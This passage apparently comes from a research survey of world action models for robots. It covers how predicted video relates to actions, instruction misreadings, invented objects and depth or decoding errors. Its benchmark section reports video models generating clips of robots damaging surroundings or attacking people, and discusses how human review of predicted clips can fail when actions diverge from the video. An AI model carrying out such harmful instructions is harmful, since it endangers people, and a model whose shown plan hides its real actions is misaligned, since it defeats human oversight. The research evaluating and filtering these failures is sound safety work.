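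The first term is the average of all the clips that could follow from this scene and this instruction. A well-trained network must therefore roughly predict what is about to happen in its first pass, and the action part can use the internal activations from that pass. The output itself would be a blur of every plausible future if it were turned into frames.

*Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026) offers a modest check on this account. It trained a small classifier to read information about future motion from a WAM's internal features. The classifier was right 68.1% of the time with features that the WAM computed from pure noise, and 63.0% of the time with features from the current frame repeated in place of the future.

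Zhou and colleagues built the finding into a controller, Simple-WAM. During training, its future tokens are pure noise in half the examples, and at run time the video part runs once. Simple-WAM takes 75 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 287 for full video generation and 62 for no future tokens. Under changed conditions, it succeeds 79.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the version that generates video. They attribute the difference to unfamiliar camera angles and backgrounds, which degrade a generated future but don't affect noise. On a real two-armed robot, training on action-free video of a held-out storing task raised Simple-WAM's success on that task from 2.2% to 87.8%. The version with full video generation reached 68.9%.

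The noise itself matters. When the researchers gave the action part zeros or learned placeholder vectors instead of the noised future tokens, success on held-out tasks in LIBERO-Spatial fell from 97.2% to about 10%. The network seems to need the kind of input on which it originally learned to make video, since extra room for computation is not enough.

A single pass over noise does not work everywhere. Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, trained controllers on DROID, 95,000 recordings of a real robot arm in 564 scenes, and tested them in places absent from the data. A Fast-WAM-style controller succeeded in 9.2% of simulated trials, compared with 96.7% for one that generated the future video first. On a real arm, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. The Fast-WAM-style controller sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the right object after a missed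 grasp. It received the instruction throughout, so the instruction and the current image were not enough to keep it on task in unfamiliar surroundings.

An action part trained on features from one pass over freshly drawn noise did as well as full generation on perturbed LIBERO tasks, but succeeded less than 3% of the time in the DROID simulation. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the low success rate mainly to a mismatch during training. Each noise sample corresponds to the clip that full denoising would produce from it. With varied data, that clip may show a different grasp or movement from the demonstration, but the network is trained to output the demonstrator's actions. The researchers found that randomly generated futures differed from the recorded ones more than ten times as much on DROID as on LIBERO.

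During training, their system, iWAM, works backward from the recorded future to find the noise that would generate it, then trains the action part on features from that noise. It also trains the video model to move between noise and clip in one step, so that a single pass contains information about one specific future. iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated DROID trials, and a variant with a faster action part succeeded in 85.0% of trials on the real arm. On varied data, then, the action part does need information about the specific future it is meant to bring about, but the video model doesn't have to generate that future as a video.

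### Interfering with the predicted future

Most of the comparisons so far are between networks trained in different ways. A more direct test is to alter the predicted future inside a working robot and see whether the actions change. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports this test on two designs whose action tokens have access to the generated future. In both, the future consists of two slots in the video model's compressed format, one earlier and one later.

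Tang and colleagues first corrupted the content by mixing each slot with fixed noise. At its strongest setting, the noise changed the predicted actions by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success. They then swapped the two slots, putting the later moment first. On familiar tasks, the swap changed the actions by a little over 2% and cut success by 6 to 11 points. Under the changed conditions of LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark used for the second row of the table above, it changed the actions by 13% to 14% and cut success by 24 to 32 points. They conclude that the generated future influences the actions mainly through its order in time, and that its exact content matters little.

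The reversal result is good evidence that the actions depend on the future tokens, although some of the damage may come from the reversed sequence being unlike anything in training. The corruption result is easier to overinterpret because the strongest setting, 0.50, leaves much of each slot intact and preserves its average values. A corrupted slot could therefore still show which object the gripper will take. Neither intervention replaces the predicted future with one in which the robot does a different task.

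*GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) predicts a single frame about every three seconds, showing how the scene will look three seconds later, and keeps it in compressed form. A separate action part, which also receives the instruction, uses that frame for the next few action chunks. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, GlanceWAM succeeded 72.2% of the time, 7.8 percentage points more than the same network trained to predict video but without the frame as an input.

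Wang and colleagues set the predicted frame to zero in a slightly simpler version of the model, and success fell from 71.5% to 61.6%. The frame had been missing in a tenth of this version's training, so the blank input was not entirely new to it. They also replaced small patches of the predicted frame with the matching patches of the current one. The actions changed most when the patch covered the spot where the predicted frame showed the gripper working, such as the edge of a cabinet door. The action part evidently uses the predicted frame to determine where the robot should move.

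Without a predicted picture of the outcome, the robot still followed the instruction successfully in 61.6% of episodes, using the words and the current image, compared with 71.5% when it had the prediction. The picture's quality hardly affected success, which was 71.2% with one denoising step and 71.5% with ten, even though one step gave a visibly less sharp frame.

Such interventions can overstate how much predicted video improves a model's performance. In *DriveWLA* (2026), deleting the tokens for predicted future frames from a trained driving planner lowered its driving score from 90.8 to 84.1, but a planner that had never had those tokens scored 89.8. Most of the drop therefore came from removing tokens that the network had learned to rely on.

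A different kind of intervention leaves the future alone and changes how strongly the instruction registers inside the network. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, studied WAMs that go for a habitual object whatever the instruction says. They ran the same image with two instructions, one naming object A and one naming object B, and recorded the activations at the parts of the image that show each object. Writing x_{j,i} for the activation at object *i* under the instruction that names *j*, they isolated the effect of being named:

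I = ½ · [ (x_{A,A} − x_{B,A}) + (x_{B,B} − x_{A,B}) ]

Each bracket compares the same object when the instruction names it and when it does not, so its colour and shape cancel out. In one WAM, the researchers amplified this component at the named object. The model's success rate on a set of picking tasks rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, and the share of trials in which it went for the right object rose from 7.0% to 80.0%. Moving the component associated with habit to the named object worked about as well. The robot pursued a different object even though the instruction, the camera image and the network's weights stayed the same.

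### Why a finished clip could mislead

These results suggest that many WAMs encode the goal in internal activations that the network computes in preparation for predicting video. The action part takes those activations as input, often together with the instruction. The network also generates the finished clip from them, and later denoising steps can determine details that the action part never used.

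In the tissue example from the previous section, the finished video could show one outcome while the robot acts on the other. The clip had a 17% chance of showing a tissue and an 83% chance of showing the whole box going up. After one pass over noise, an ordinary video model has computed something like the average of the two. The action part then has to produce one movement, and if someone finishes the clip for inspection, further denoising also settles on one outcome. If these two choices were independent, they would disagree 2 × 0.17 × 0.83, or about 28%, of the time. In a real system, both depend on shared activations and perhaps on the same noise, so they would probably disagree less often. The rate should be lower still in iWAM, because its training ties the noise to a specific future. No one seems to have measured the rate in either kind of system.

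Some designs produce no finished clip to inspect, which matters for any safety check that relies on watching the clip before the robot moves. *Long-WAM* (2026) stops denoising while the video is still about nine-tenths noise and never converts it to pixels. Someone could finish the clip afterwards, but the robot would not have acted on the finished version.

There is also evidence that the clip can be a good record. *GreenWAM* (2026) compares the frames a WAM predicted with the frames its camera recorded after each action chunk. In successful episodes in familiar scenes, the predictions were accurate, and much closer to the real frames than a repeat of the last observed frame would have been. In one failure, the robot stacked blocks in the same wrong order that the predicted frames had shown, so a person watching the prediction could have caught the mistake. In another failure, in a randomised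 scene, the predicted frames did not match what happened. DreamZero's developers also report that its actions follow its video closely.

Agreement between the predicted video and the arm's movements does not show that the video controls them, since one network produces both from the same inputs. A clip that reliably matches the robot's behaviour is useful to a viewer whatever causes the match, but without a causal link the match may not hold when conditions change. The studies above found the largest differences between designs in unfamiliar conditions, which is also where a person would most want to check the plan.

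The case is strongest for the few designs that these groups tested. Fast-WAM, iWAM and Zhou and colleagues' controllers all combine the 5-billion-parameter version of the video generator Wan with an action part of about 1 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues note that their conclusions may not hold for larger models or for models with extensive robot pretraining. Most of the trials took place in simulation, many of them in variants of LIBERO. The argument does not apply to systems like NEO's, where the instruction affects the arm only through the predicted video.

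### Swapping in the wrong video

None of these experiments made the predicted video and the instruction conflict about the goal, as a decisive test would. Experimenters could set out a red cup and a blue cup that demonstrators had picked up equally often, and ask the robot for the red one. Before the action part runs, they would replace the predicted future with one from a run in which the instruction named the blue cup. Closing the gripper on the blue cup would show that the predicted future sets the goal, while closing it on the red cup would show that the direct path does.

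The swap itself could disrupt the robot's behavior, so the test needs a control in which the replacement comes from another run with the red cup. It should also include scenes unlike the training data, because the difference may not show up in familiar scenes. Some trials could swap the finished clip, and others only the activations from the first pass. Comparing them would show which of the two the arm's actions depend on.

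Zhang and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Swann and colleagues on π0.5, a VLA. Copying the image-token activations from a run with one instruction into a run with another could redirect the arm to the first run's target. In a WAM, the activations to copy would be those of the future-frame tokens.

For controllers that stop after one pass, a simpler measurement would also help. Researchers could save the noise from each run, finish the clip from it afterwards, and count how often the arm in the clip chose the same object as the real arm. The count would be most informative when the scene and instruction leave two outcomes about equally likely, because if the same outcome is very likely in both the clip and the real run, they will usually agree whether or not one controls the other.

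## Instructions misread in the predicted video

When told to "pull tissue", NEO's planner sometimes generates a clip of the robot lifting the whole tissue box, and the robot then reaches for the box. 1X found that the robot succeeded close to 0% of the time when it executed bad clips. That figure covers clips that looked wrong for any reason, including bad physics, and the company does not say how many showed the wrong task.

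An instruction misreading occurs when a robot pursues a different task, object or outcome from the one the instruction named. In a predicted video, it can take several forms:

- The arm takes the wrong object, such as the blue cup when the request was for the red one.
- The arm does the wrong thing with the right object, or does the right things in the wrong order.
- The object ends up in the wrong place.
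- The request is impossible, and the clip "fulfils" it by changing the scene, for example by adding a cup that isn't on the real table.
- The request is unsafe, and the clip shows the robot carrying it out.

The tissue-box clip shows both the wrong object and the wrong action. In the unsafe case, the clip follows the instruction exactly, so it is not strictly a misreading. Researchers test for it alongside the misreadings because both involve a convincing clip of something the robot should not do.

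### Misreadings that reached a real robot

1X's clearest example after the tissue box is a dish-scrubbing task. The company compared three versions of its planner, running each 30 times per task on the same robot. The full version had trained on first-person human video and the expanded captions described earlier. The second had the expanded captions but no human video, and the third had neither. Both reduced versions misread the instruction, and only the full version ever succeeded. Expanded captions alone were therefore not enough for this task. 1X did not test human video with short captions, so the trial cannot show whether the expanded captions were necessary. On "grab chips", the one task that resembled the robot training data, all three versions did about equally well.

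DreamZero has made similar mistakes. Ye and colleagues describe a trial in which the robot was supposed to draw a line on a whiteboard. The generated video showed the left arm picking up the marker and passing it to the right arm, and the real robot made the same handover instead of drawing. In another trial, the robot had to open an oven before handling some bread. The video showed it picking up the bread first, so the robot did the same and got stuck at the oven with the bread in its grip.

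These are individual cases, but *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports how often a policy from the robot maker AgiBot followed instructions. The policy's inverse dynamics model also receives no text. The tests involved only picking and placing, the robot's most reliable skills, so that a failure was more likely to reflect a misread instruction than poor motor skill. Each scene allowed several actions, only one of which matched the instruction. In 295 trials on a real robot, the arm reached only the correct object or container 83.1% of the time and completed the task 72.9% of the time.

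The robot performed far below its average when the instruction referred to order, as in "second from the left". It reached the right object in 13.3% of these picking trials and the right container in 26.7% of the placing trials. When the instruction identified the target by name, colour, shape or simple position, such as left or near, the robot reached it in at least 90% of trials. When the instruction referred to size, the rates were 82.5% for picking and 65.7% for placing.

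### Instruction following in generated clips

Robot trials are slow, so most of the evidence comes from grading the predicted videos. In *Say, Dream, and Act*, Gu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested four video generators, Wan and three from NVIDIA's Cosmos family, before adapting any of them to their robot. The instruction was to pick up a block of a named colour and put it in a wooden box. The table gives the percentage of clips that passed each stage.

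| Generator | Arm moves towards the named block | Gripper grasps it | Block ends up in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-2B | 96 | 86 | 70 |
| Cosmos-14B | 90 | 82 | 76 |
| Cosmos-14B, further trained on DROID | 78 | 58 | 34 |
| Wan-14B | 54 | 44 | 20 |

Almost half of Wan's clips failed the first stage, which required the arm to travel more than halfway to the correct block. In one, for the instruction "Move the blue block into the wooden box", the arm heads for the box as though it already held the block. Gu and colleagues attribute Wan's results to a lack of training on manipulation. But more robot footage does not always make a generator follow instructions better. The version of Cosmos trained on DROID, which contains plenty of manipulation, did worse than the original. The researchers think the cause was training on several camera views at once, which did not match their single camera.

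*RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test. It pairs still images from the DROID recordings with instructions, giving 1,207 pairs in four scenarios. In the 533 normal pairs, the task is ordinary and feasible. In another 345, it is feasible but harder, because the target is partly hidden, an obstacle is in the way or the wording is vague. In the 228 counterfactual pairs, the instruction conflicts with the picture or with physics. In the remaining 101, called adversarial, the instruction is for the robot to damage its surroundings or attack a person.

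Seven video models generated clips for 180 of these pairs, ten from each of 18 subcategories. Three people rated each of the 1,260 videos on up to 13 criteria, using a five-point scale. The table shows the average scores for task completion, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Normal | Feasible but harder | Counterfactual | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling-v2.6 | 0.842 | 0.803 | 0.725 | 0.746 |
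| Veo-3.1-Fast | 0.650 | 0.682 | 0.633 | 0.625 |
| Cosmos-2B | 0.750 | 0.552 | 0.483 | 0.446 |
| Cosmos-14B | 0.658 | 0.556 | 0.504 | 0.417 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.683 | 0.414 | 0.378 | 0.483 |
| LingBot-World | 0.600 | 0.460 | 0.396 | 0.438 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.489 | 0.475 |

A score of 0.5 means the clip had the right action and object but did not finish the task, and 0.75 means it largely finished the task. Most models therefore did not largely finish even ordinary tasks. The normal scores are the least certain because they rest on only ten image-instruction pairs. In one of these, Cosmos-14B failed to find and handle the pencil case named in the instruction.

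Scores fell for six of the seven models when the feasible tasks became harder. Kling, the strongest model, did better when the difficulty was in the wording (pronouns and generic references) than when it was in the scene (hidden targets or tasks that required a particular path).

### Impossible requests

A high score in the two right-hand columns can be a bad sign. If the instruction is to move a white cup and there is none in the picture, a sensible assistant would say so or do nothing. But a video model has to produce a clip, and the clip can show the task being completed only if a white cup appears. In one published example, Cosmos-14B and Kling both added the cup and showed the task being carried out.

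The raters judged task completion only by whether the clip matched the instruction, ignoring physical plausibility. On counterfactual tasks, which conflict with the scene or with physics, Kling scored 0.725, equivalent to 3.9 out of 5 and close to "largely completed". Among clips that scored above 4 out of 5 for completion, Li and colleagues found that the counterfactual ones scored lower than the normal ones on realism, on whether the object and container matched the original picture, and on the stability of the background and the arm. The counterfactual clips often appeared to succeed because the model had altered the scene.

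However, the score averages six kinds of conflict, including objects in a different place or of a different colour from the ones described, so it is not a count of invented objects. If someone asks for the mug on the shelf and the only mug is on the table, they may want the robot to take that one, and raters could reasonably give a clip of this some credit.

These tests grade only the predicted videos. The researchers kept the work offline partly because running unsafe instructions on real machines would be dangerous. If a robot acted on a clip with an invented cup, it would presumably reach for an empty spot or close its gripper on whatever was there. DreamZero would at least receive a new picture without the cup after each action chunk, but its next prediction might include the cup again.

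### Unsafe requests

For adversarial requests, the raters also scored how far each clip avoided the dangerous behaviour. Li and colleagues break these scores down for two models, with ten clips for each type of harm. The robot carried out the dangerous action, in full or with reduced force, in nine of Kling's ten clips about damaging the surroundings and eight of its ten about attacking people, compared with five and three for Veo. One Kling clip showed the robot gripping a racket and swinging it towards a person. Kling also had higher completion scores in all four scenarios, so in this small sample the model that followed instructions better also produced more clips of dangerous behaviour.

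Adding safety wording to Kling's prompt helped only partly. The researchers tried permitting a safe alternative, asking for no action, and forbidding the specific harm, but between 40% and 60% of the clips still showed the dangerous behaviour.

Checking the request before generating any video worked much better. A vision-language model given the picture and the instruction rejected 87% of the counterfactual requests and 97% of the adversarial ones. The results do not include a rejection rate for normal requests, so it is unclear how many of those such a filter would block.

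### Captions and wording

A planner may misread an instruction because the text likelihood described earlier doesn't distinguish the right clip from the wrong one, or because the prior, learned from the training footage, favours the wrong one too strongly. Captions that leave out details can contribute to the first problem. If the training data describe every clip of someone taking a snack as "pick up the snack", a network has little chance to learn what "in the light-blue package" refers to.

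Robot data sets contain many such captions. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SWAM*, examined nine data sets and found that 145,430 recordings shared only 592 instructions, or about 246 recordings for each. To test whether this matters, they trained versions of a world action model on the same footage with captions of different lengths. Brief captions named the action and object. Medium ones added details such as colour or position, and detailed ones also described which hand moved and in what order. They then trained every version further on the same simulated tasks in tidy scenes.

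In tidy test scenes, caption detail made almost no difference, and every version succeeded in 82% to 84% of trials. In scenes with random clutter, backgrounds, lighting and camera positions, success rose from 47.2% with brief captions to 49.6% with medium ones and 53.5% with detailed ones, and it reached 55.0% when the captions also described the surroundings. This is consistent with detailed captions helping a robot pick out the right object among several. However, the test scenes varied in other ways too, and success rates don't show whether a robot misread the instruction or dropped the object.

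Two further comparisons suggest that detail is only part of the explanation. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the detailed captions among the segments of each recording, so that many described the wrong moment, success fell only from 53.5% to 52.0%. That difference could be chance, although the shuffled captions would still have named many of the right objects. In a separate test on robot recordings, they replaced each short instruction with 100 paraphrases that added no information about the particular clip, and success rose from 50.8% to 54.8%. Full descriptions raised it to 56.2%, so about three-quarters of the benefit came from varied wording alone.

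1X found a similar benefit in the clips themselves. Annotators accepted or rejected clips from three test sets, each with 500 pairs of starting images and prompts, and expanded captions raised the acceptance rate on all three. 1X says this is because the captions resemble the detailed text originally used to train video generators and specify the motion more clearly.

### Matching the caption to the clip

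VPP2 takes this approach furthest. Its captions follow a template that covers how the robot does the task, which hand or gripper moves, which object it handles and how the camera moves. If several objects are similar, the caption identifies the right one by its appearance or position. Guo and colleagues also cut the training footage so that each clip shows one complete event. A fixed-length clip captioned "put the cup in the sink" might end before the cup gets there.

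They tested the resulting video model on 50 instructions for human hands and 50 for robots, and used a GPT-based judge to decide whether each clip followed its instruction.

| Model | Human hands | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-14B, the starting point | 32% | 4% |
| VPP2, trained on fixed-length clips | 48% | 42% |
| Cosmos3-64B | 70% | 78% |
| VPP2, trained on complete events | 80% | 90% |

VPP2 beat Cosmos3-64B, a model more than four times its size, by an average of 11 percentage points, or 11 clips out of 100, which is close to what chance alone might produce. The gains over Wan and the fixed-length version are much larger and more convincing. Using an automatic judge is less of a concern than it might seem, because in RoboTrustBench, GPT-5.4's task-completion scores correlated with human scores (0.62) almost as strongly as the human raters' scores correlated with one another (0.65).

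The planner that controls the robot is a modified version of the one in this test. After training the planner on complete events, Guo and colleagues train it further on clips of a fixed duration and compress it to run in a single step. The published scores do not show how well it still follows instructions after those changes.

Robot results suggest that VPP2 can often follow changed instructions, within limits. On a version of LIBERO that keeps the scenes but changes what the instruction asks for, VPP2 succeeded in 47.8% of trials, while the best of five vision-language-action models succeeded in 6.8%. But on RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, VPP2 completed only 4.1% of tasks whose instructions were new, even though its training data included the necessary skills. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, completed 31.0% of them.

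Detailed captions also create a problem, because people don't phrase their instructions like the template. A vision-language model that expands "grab the cup" into a detailed caption can specify the wrong cup before the planner starts. Expansion doesn't guarantee a good clip either, since several models in RoboTrustBench rewrote their prompts by default and still produced the failures described above.

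### Clutter and common tasks

Each extra object in a scene increases the number of clips a video model could predict from the same starting image. The instruction "pick up the cup" is clear enough when there is one cup on the table, but when there are three it fits three clips equally well, and only the model's prior makes one more likely than the others.

Common footage can even determine whether the predicted video shows a human or a robot doing the task. Li and colleagues gave models 20 ordinary instructions along with pictures that showed a robot arm. Wan2.2 showed a human hand doing the task in 75% of its clips, and HunyuanVideo-1.5 did so in 55%. Starting the instruction with "use the robotic arm to" cut those figures to 10% and 0%. The researchers attribute this to human-action priors that the models fall back on when the prompt doesn't mention a robot. They added the phrase to every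 instruction in the main benchmark, so its scores do not include this kind of error.

Rare wording also causes trouble. The AgiBot robot did worst in tests on words about order, which appear in 0.13% of its training instructions. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because words about shape appear in only 0.67% and the robot handled those well. Working out which object is second from the left may be harder than recognising a round one.

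The robot's position can also bias it towards the wrong task. *GE-Act 2.0* reports that earlier and weaker versions of the policy often continued towards an object after the instruction had changed to a different one, probably because a gripper that reaches an object in the training recordings almost always grasps it. The final version did change course in a few demonstrations, but the developers did not measure how reliably it does so. If a robot replans as it moves, a misreading could reinforce itself, because once the arm has started towards the tissue box, each new camera image looks more like the beginning of a box-lifting clip.

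### Why action training can weaken the video model

Guo and colleagues give two reasons why earlier WAMs often predict the wrong motion in unfamiliar situations. First, developers optimise video generators mainly for attractive, creative footage, so the models start out poor at following manipulation instructions. Second, adding an action part, or training the network to predict actions, can damage the video model's existing ability to generalise.

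*Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio* (Mishra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a robot that had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and a bowl on a cabinet might have to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Fast-WAM succeeded in 97.6% of familiar LIBERO tasks but only 9.4% of recombined ones. The success rates of two other policies built on video models fell from about 98.5% to 10.5% and 6.4%.

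These results show that the whole policy generalises badly, but they don't show that the video model has got worse. The action part might be failing to use good predictions, and Mishra and colleagues found examples of that too. Predicting further into the future often improved the plan shown in the video without making the robot more successful.

*GE-Act 2.0* uses a simple model to show how training could damage the video planner. Suppose either of two cups would satisfy an instruction, and the person in the recording took the left one. During training, the planner may generate a valid clip of the right-hand cup being taken. The action part must then match the recorded movement towards the left cup while receiving a video of the other. If the resulting error signal also changes the planner, it can penalise correct predictions. In a toy system with four equally likely outcomes, training on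 this signal alone made the planner's predictions lose their variety. Keeping the original video loss preserved the variety, but the action part still learned to output an average of the conflicting movements. The developers fixed this by generating several clips for each example and training only on those whose implied actions best matched the recording.

VPP2's developers take a different precaution, freezing the video model's original weights early in action training and adjusting the model only through a small set of added weights. They do this because the action part starts with random weights, so its early error signals are of little use to the video model. They do not report what happens without this precaution. Mishra and colleagues got their best results on recombined tasks by training video and actions together while adjusting the video model in this way, which offers some support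 for small adjustments.

### Seeing the mistake before the robot moves

A video policy has an obvious advantage over a VLA here because it shows what the robot is about to do. Anyone who saw the tissue-box clip could have stopped NEO, and the same is true of the marker and bread clips. Invented objects, such as a cup, should be especially easy to catch because they appear in the clip but not in the current camera image.

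The advantage disappears if the action part doesn't follow the video. In one recombined task, Mishra and colleagues saw the video model generate the correct plan, but the action part repeated a movement from training instead. A person checking that clip would have approved it. The robot also did a familiar task correctly even though the video showed the wrong outcome, so stopping it would have been a mistake.

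To find out when the action part uses the prediction, they measured how its attention was divided:

temporal ratio = attention to predicted frames / attention to the current frame

The ratio was generally higher in successful episodes. Within an episode, it rose when the robot was choosing an object or destination and fell while it was grasping or placing something. A low ratio while the robot is choosing an object might therefore indicate that the clip is a poor predictor of what the robot will do. This indicator would be imperfect, because attention shows which inputs the network uses but not how they change its actions.

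A person also needs time to check the predicted video. NEO waits for each clip to finish, so a person could check it then. DreamZero replans too often for that, and its previews are so short that they may show only the start of a reach, before it is clear which object the arm will take. *GE-Act 2.0* describes a planner that predicts closely spaced frames for the next few movements and a few widely spaced frames up to the end of the task. This is a useful compromise because the later frames could show a viewer where the robot is heading.

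1X's near-zero success rate on bad clips suggests that a person who rejects a clip is usually right to do so. It doesn't show how many misread clips a person would approve. To measure that, researchers would need to have people approve or reject each clip, then run the robot on all of them, including the rejected ones.

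## Predicted successes that the robot cannot carry out

Even when the planner shows the right task, the robot may fail to do it. 1X reports that NEO's clips are sometimes "overly optimistic" about finishing the task and depth. A clip can look plausible but break a real-world constraint, for example by changing an object or putting the hand at the wrong distance. If the distance is wrong, the real arm stops short of the object or goes past it, even though the clip showed it succeeding. 1X says its training on robot data greatly reduces these errors, but doesn't report how often they occur.

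Between a clip of the right task and a robot doing that task, three things can go wrong:

- The clip is physically false. An object appears from nowhere, changes size or floats, so no robot could reproduce what the clip shows.
- The clip looks true but has the wrong depth or contact. The hand seems to reach the mug, but in the real room it would close a few centimetres in front of it.
- The clip is good, but the system turns it into the wrong movements.

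When a robot cannot carry out a success it predicted, developers need to know whether the predicted clip was false or the system decoded a good clip badly into actions. A better video generator would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

### Clips that show impossible events

*ExoActor* (2026) controls a humanoid using generated third-person video. In one clip, the generator turned a small umbrella into a much larger one, which made the interaction wrong. *EVA* (2026), which rewards generators for video that a robot can execute, describes clips in which the robot's arm changes shape or jumps between frames. An inverse dynamics model can convert such flaws into unstable motor commands.

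*Dream2Flow* (2025) tracks how an object moves in a generated clip and has the robot reproduce that movement. In 60 trials on a real robot, 12 failures came from the video. In half of those, the generator had distorted an object implausibly or added a new one, which broke the tracking or sent the real object to the wrong place.

Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WFM-Eval*, measured such errors in five generators. They compared generated clips with real recordings of the same tasks, 92 from a humanoid called GR1 and 210 from a two-armed AgiBot robot in a kitchen. A vision model located each object in every frame. Software then counted objects that appeared, disappeared, drifted or jumped when nothing similar happened in the recording. The severity score for a clip is

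severity = min(1, total weight of events / (frames × objects))

An invented object has a weight of 10, a vanished object 8, a jump 5 and a drift 3. The table gives each generator's average severity (lower is better), with its rank in brackets.

| Generator | GR1 | AgiBot |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Predict2 | 0.396 (1) | 0.699 (5) |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.436 (2) | 0.630 (2) |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.482 (3) | 0.596 (1) |
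| Cosmos Predict2.5 | 0.501 (4) | 0.682 (4) |
| Wan2.2 | 0.518 (5) | 0.661 (3) |

Predict2, which NVIDIA built for robotics, was the best generator on one robot and the worst on the other. Khose and colleagues think that its specialised training helps with familiar robots and hurts elsewhere. A developer therefore can't choose a generator by its score on someone else's robot. A newer version isn't always better, either. Predict2.5 invented objects 52% more often than Predict2 at the same resolution and frame rate on GR1, although it kept them steadier once they appeared.

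The researchers found that invented and vanishing objects separated the generators more than any other error. Their score can wrongly count a clip as drift when the robot does the task properly but puts the cup down in a different spot from the recording. They also checked whether the ranking was related to robot performance. Policies they trained using Predict2 and Predict2.5 succeeded in 95.45% and 86.70% of LIBERO trials, respectively, which matches the order on GR1. With only one pair of models, the match could easily be a coincidence.

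### Depth and contact that the picture doesn't settle

A single camera image leaves distance partly open. An object of width *W* at distance *Z* from the camera covers a width of

w = f · W / Z

pixels, where *f* is a constant of the camera. A cup 8 cm wide at 50 cm covers exactly as many pixels as a cup 8.8 cm wide at 55 cm. Shadows and familiar sizes help to tell them apart, but a hand aimed at one would miss the other by 5 cm. 1X attributes NEO's undershooting and overshooting to pretraining on single-camera video, and suggests adding depth or stereo input in future.

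Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream.exe*, measured how much depth errors can lower a robot's success rate. Their test, which covers 101 kitchen tasks, converts a video into a robot trajectory by tracking points on the gripper and the object and estimating how far away they are, then runs the resulting movements in a simulator. As a reference, the researchers used videos of actual simulator runs instead of generated clips. The robot succeeded in 60.4% of those trials when the system estimated depth, and in 98.1% when the simulator supplied the true depth. On tasks with several objects, the figures were 38.1% and 95.2%.

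Nothing was wrong with those videos, so the error came from decoding them. A clip with the wrong depth is hard to distinguish from a clip that the system decodes badly, because frames contain no explicit distances and a later stage always has to infer them. For a generated clip, correct inference can also be impossible, because the frames may not correspond to any consistent arrangement of objects in space.

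Contact is even harder to see. A gripper that holds a mug and one that surrounds it with a two-millimetre gap can look the same, particularly when the fingers hide the gap. Most failures in the generated clips that Zhao and colleagues tested came from "phantom grasps", where the gripper only appears to hold the object, and from breakdowns in the arm's motion.

### Good clips decoded into wrong movements

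*ExoActor* also describes an error that arose after the video was generated. The video correctly showed a hand gripping a bottle with a vertical grasp, but the software that estimated the motion often turned the wrist horizontal.

The clearest evidence that decoding matters comes from *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which introduces a system called VERA. Like UniPi, it has a video planner and a separate inverse dynamics model. UniPi's inverse model estimates the action directly from two frames. VERA's first predicts how each pixel would move if each motor moved slightly:

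δp = J(p, o) · δa

Here δa is a small change in the motor commands, δp is the resulting shift of pixel *p*, and *J* is a small matrix that a network predicts for each pixel from the image *o*. At run time, VERA measures how far each pixel moves between two predicted frames, v(p), and looks for the action that best explains all of the movement at once:

δa = arg min Σ_p ‖ J(p, o) · δa − v(p) ‖² + λ ‖δa‖²

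The last term favours small actions when the action is unclear from the picture. In simulation, the researchers kept the planner the same and changed only the inverse dynamics model. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Direct model, as in UniPi | VERA's model |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a cube in a 16-joint hand | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Manipulation with a 7-joint arm | 0.0 | 94.0 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 74.4 | 92.5 |

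On the first two tasks, the same planner succeeded 70% and 94% of the time with VERA's decoder but was useless with the weaker one. Anyone who saw only the weaker robot's success rate might have blamed the video. The weaker decoder, which predicted actions directly, was the researchers' own version of UniPi's, and the comparison doesn't isolate what made VERA's better. A third decoder also predicted actions directly but received the pixel movements as well. It reconstructed the arm's actions more accurately than VERA's did, but the published results give no success rate for it.

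VERA's method loses accuracy when little moves in the picture, because v(p) is then close to zero. The system also can't work out forces from colour images. The researchers acknowledge both limitations.

An inverse dynamics model can also be accurate on recorded video but inaccurate on generated clips. *StableIDM* (2026), which handles footage where part of the arm is out of view, reports that even plausible generated clips differ a lot from the real video used to train such models.

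Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Foresight Actionable*, found a similar gap inside a world action model that they built from Cosmos Predict2.5 and ran on an XPENG humanoid. The model could generate a plausible video of the arm going to the correct object while the real arm missed. To find out why, they examined where the action part's attention went. When the instruction was to put a banana in a box, much of the attention went to the idle left hand and the table, and too little went to the place where the right hand would meet the banana.

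To test what affected the predicted action, they also overwrote the video part's internal features one location at a time and measured how much the action changed. In one example, it changed most when they overwrote the features at the location of a person in the background.

When the researchers replaced features with their mean value, disturbing the contact area changed the action on average 8.4 times as much as disturbing the background. When they set features to zero, it changed the action only 1.95 times as much. The action part was therefore using the contact area, but background details could still disrupt its actions.

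To reduce the mismatch, Qiu and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes one layer of the video part towards the features of DINOv2, a vision network whose features group an image into coherent objects and surfaces. The ratios rose to 10.3 and 2.82, and success in familiar conditions rose from 34% to 80%. But when the action part received only the adjusted layer, it never succeeded at opening a steamer and moving a bun, so object recognition alone was not enough. Qiu and colleagues tested few tasks, and they say their method does not fully solve the mismatch, which remains hard to quantify.

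The model's design may explain part of the mismatch. Its action part, like some of the controllers described earlier, uses features from a single pass over pure noise, so it never receives the plausible finished clip. A rough early estimate could be good enough to choose the banana but too vague to locate its middle.

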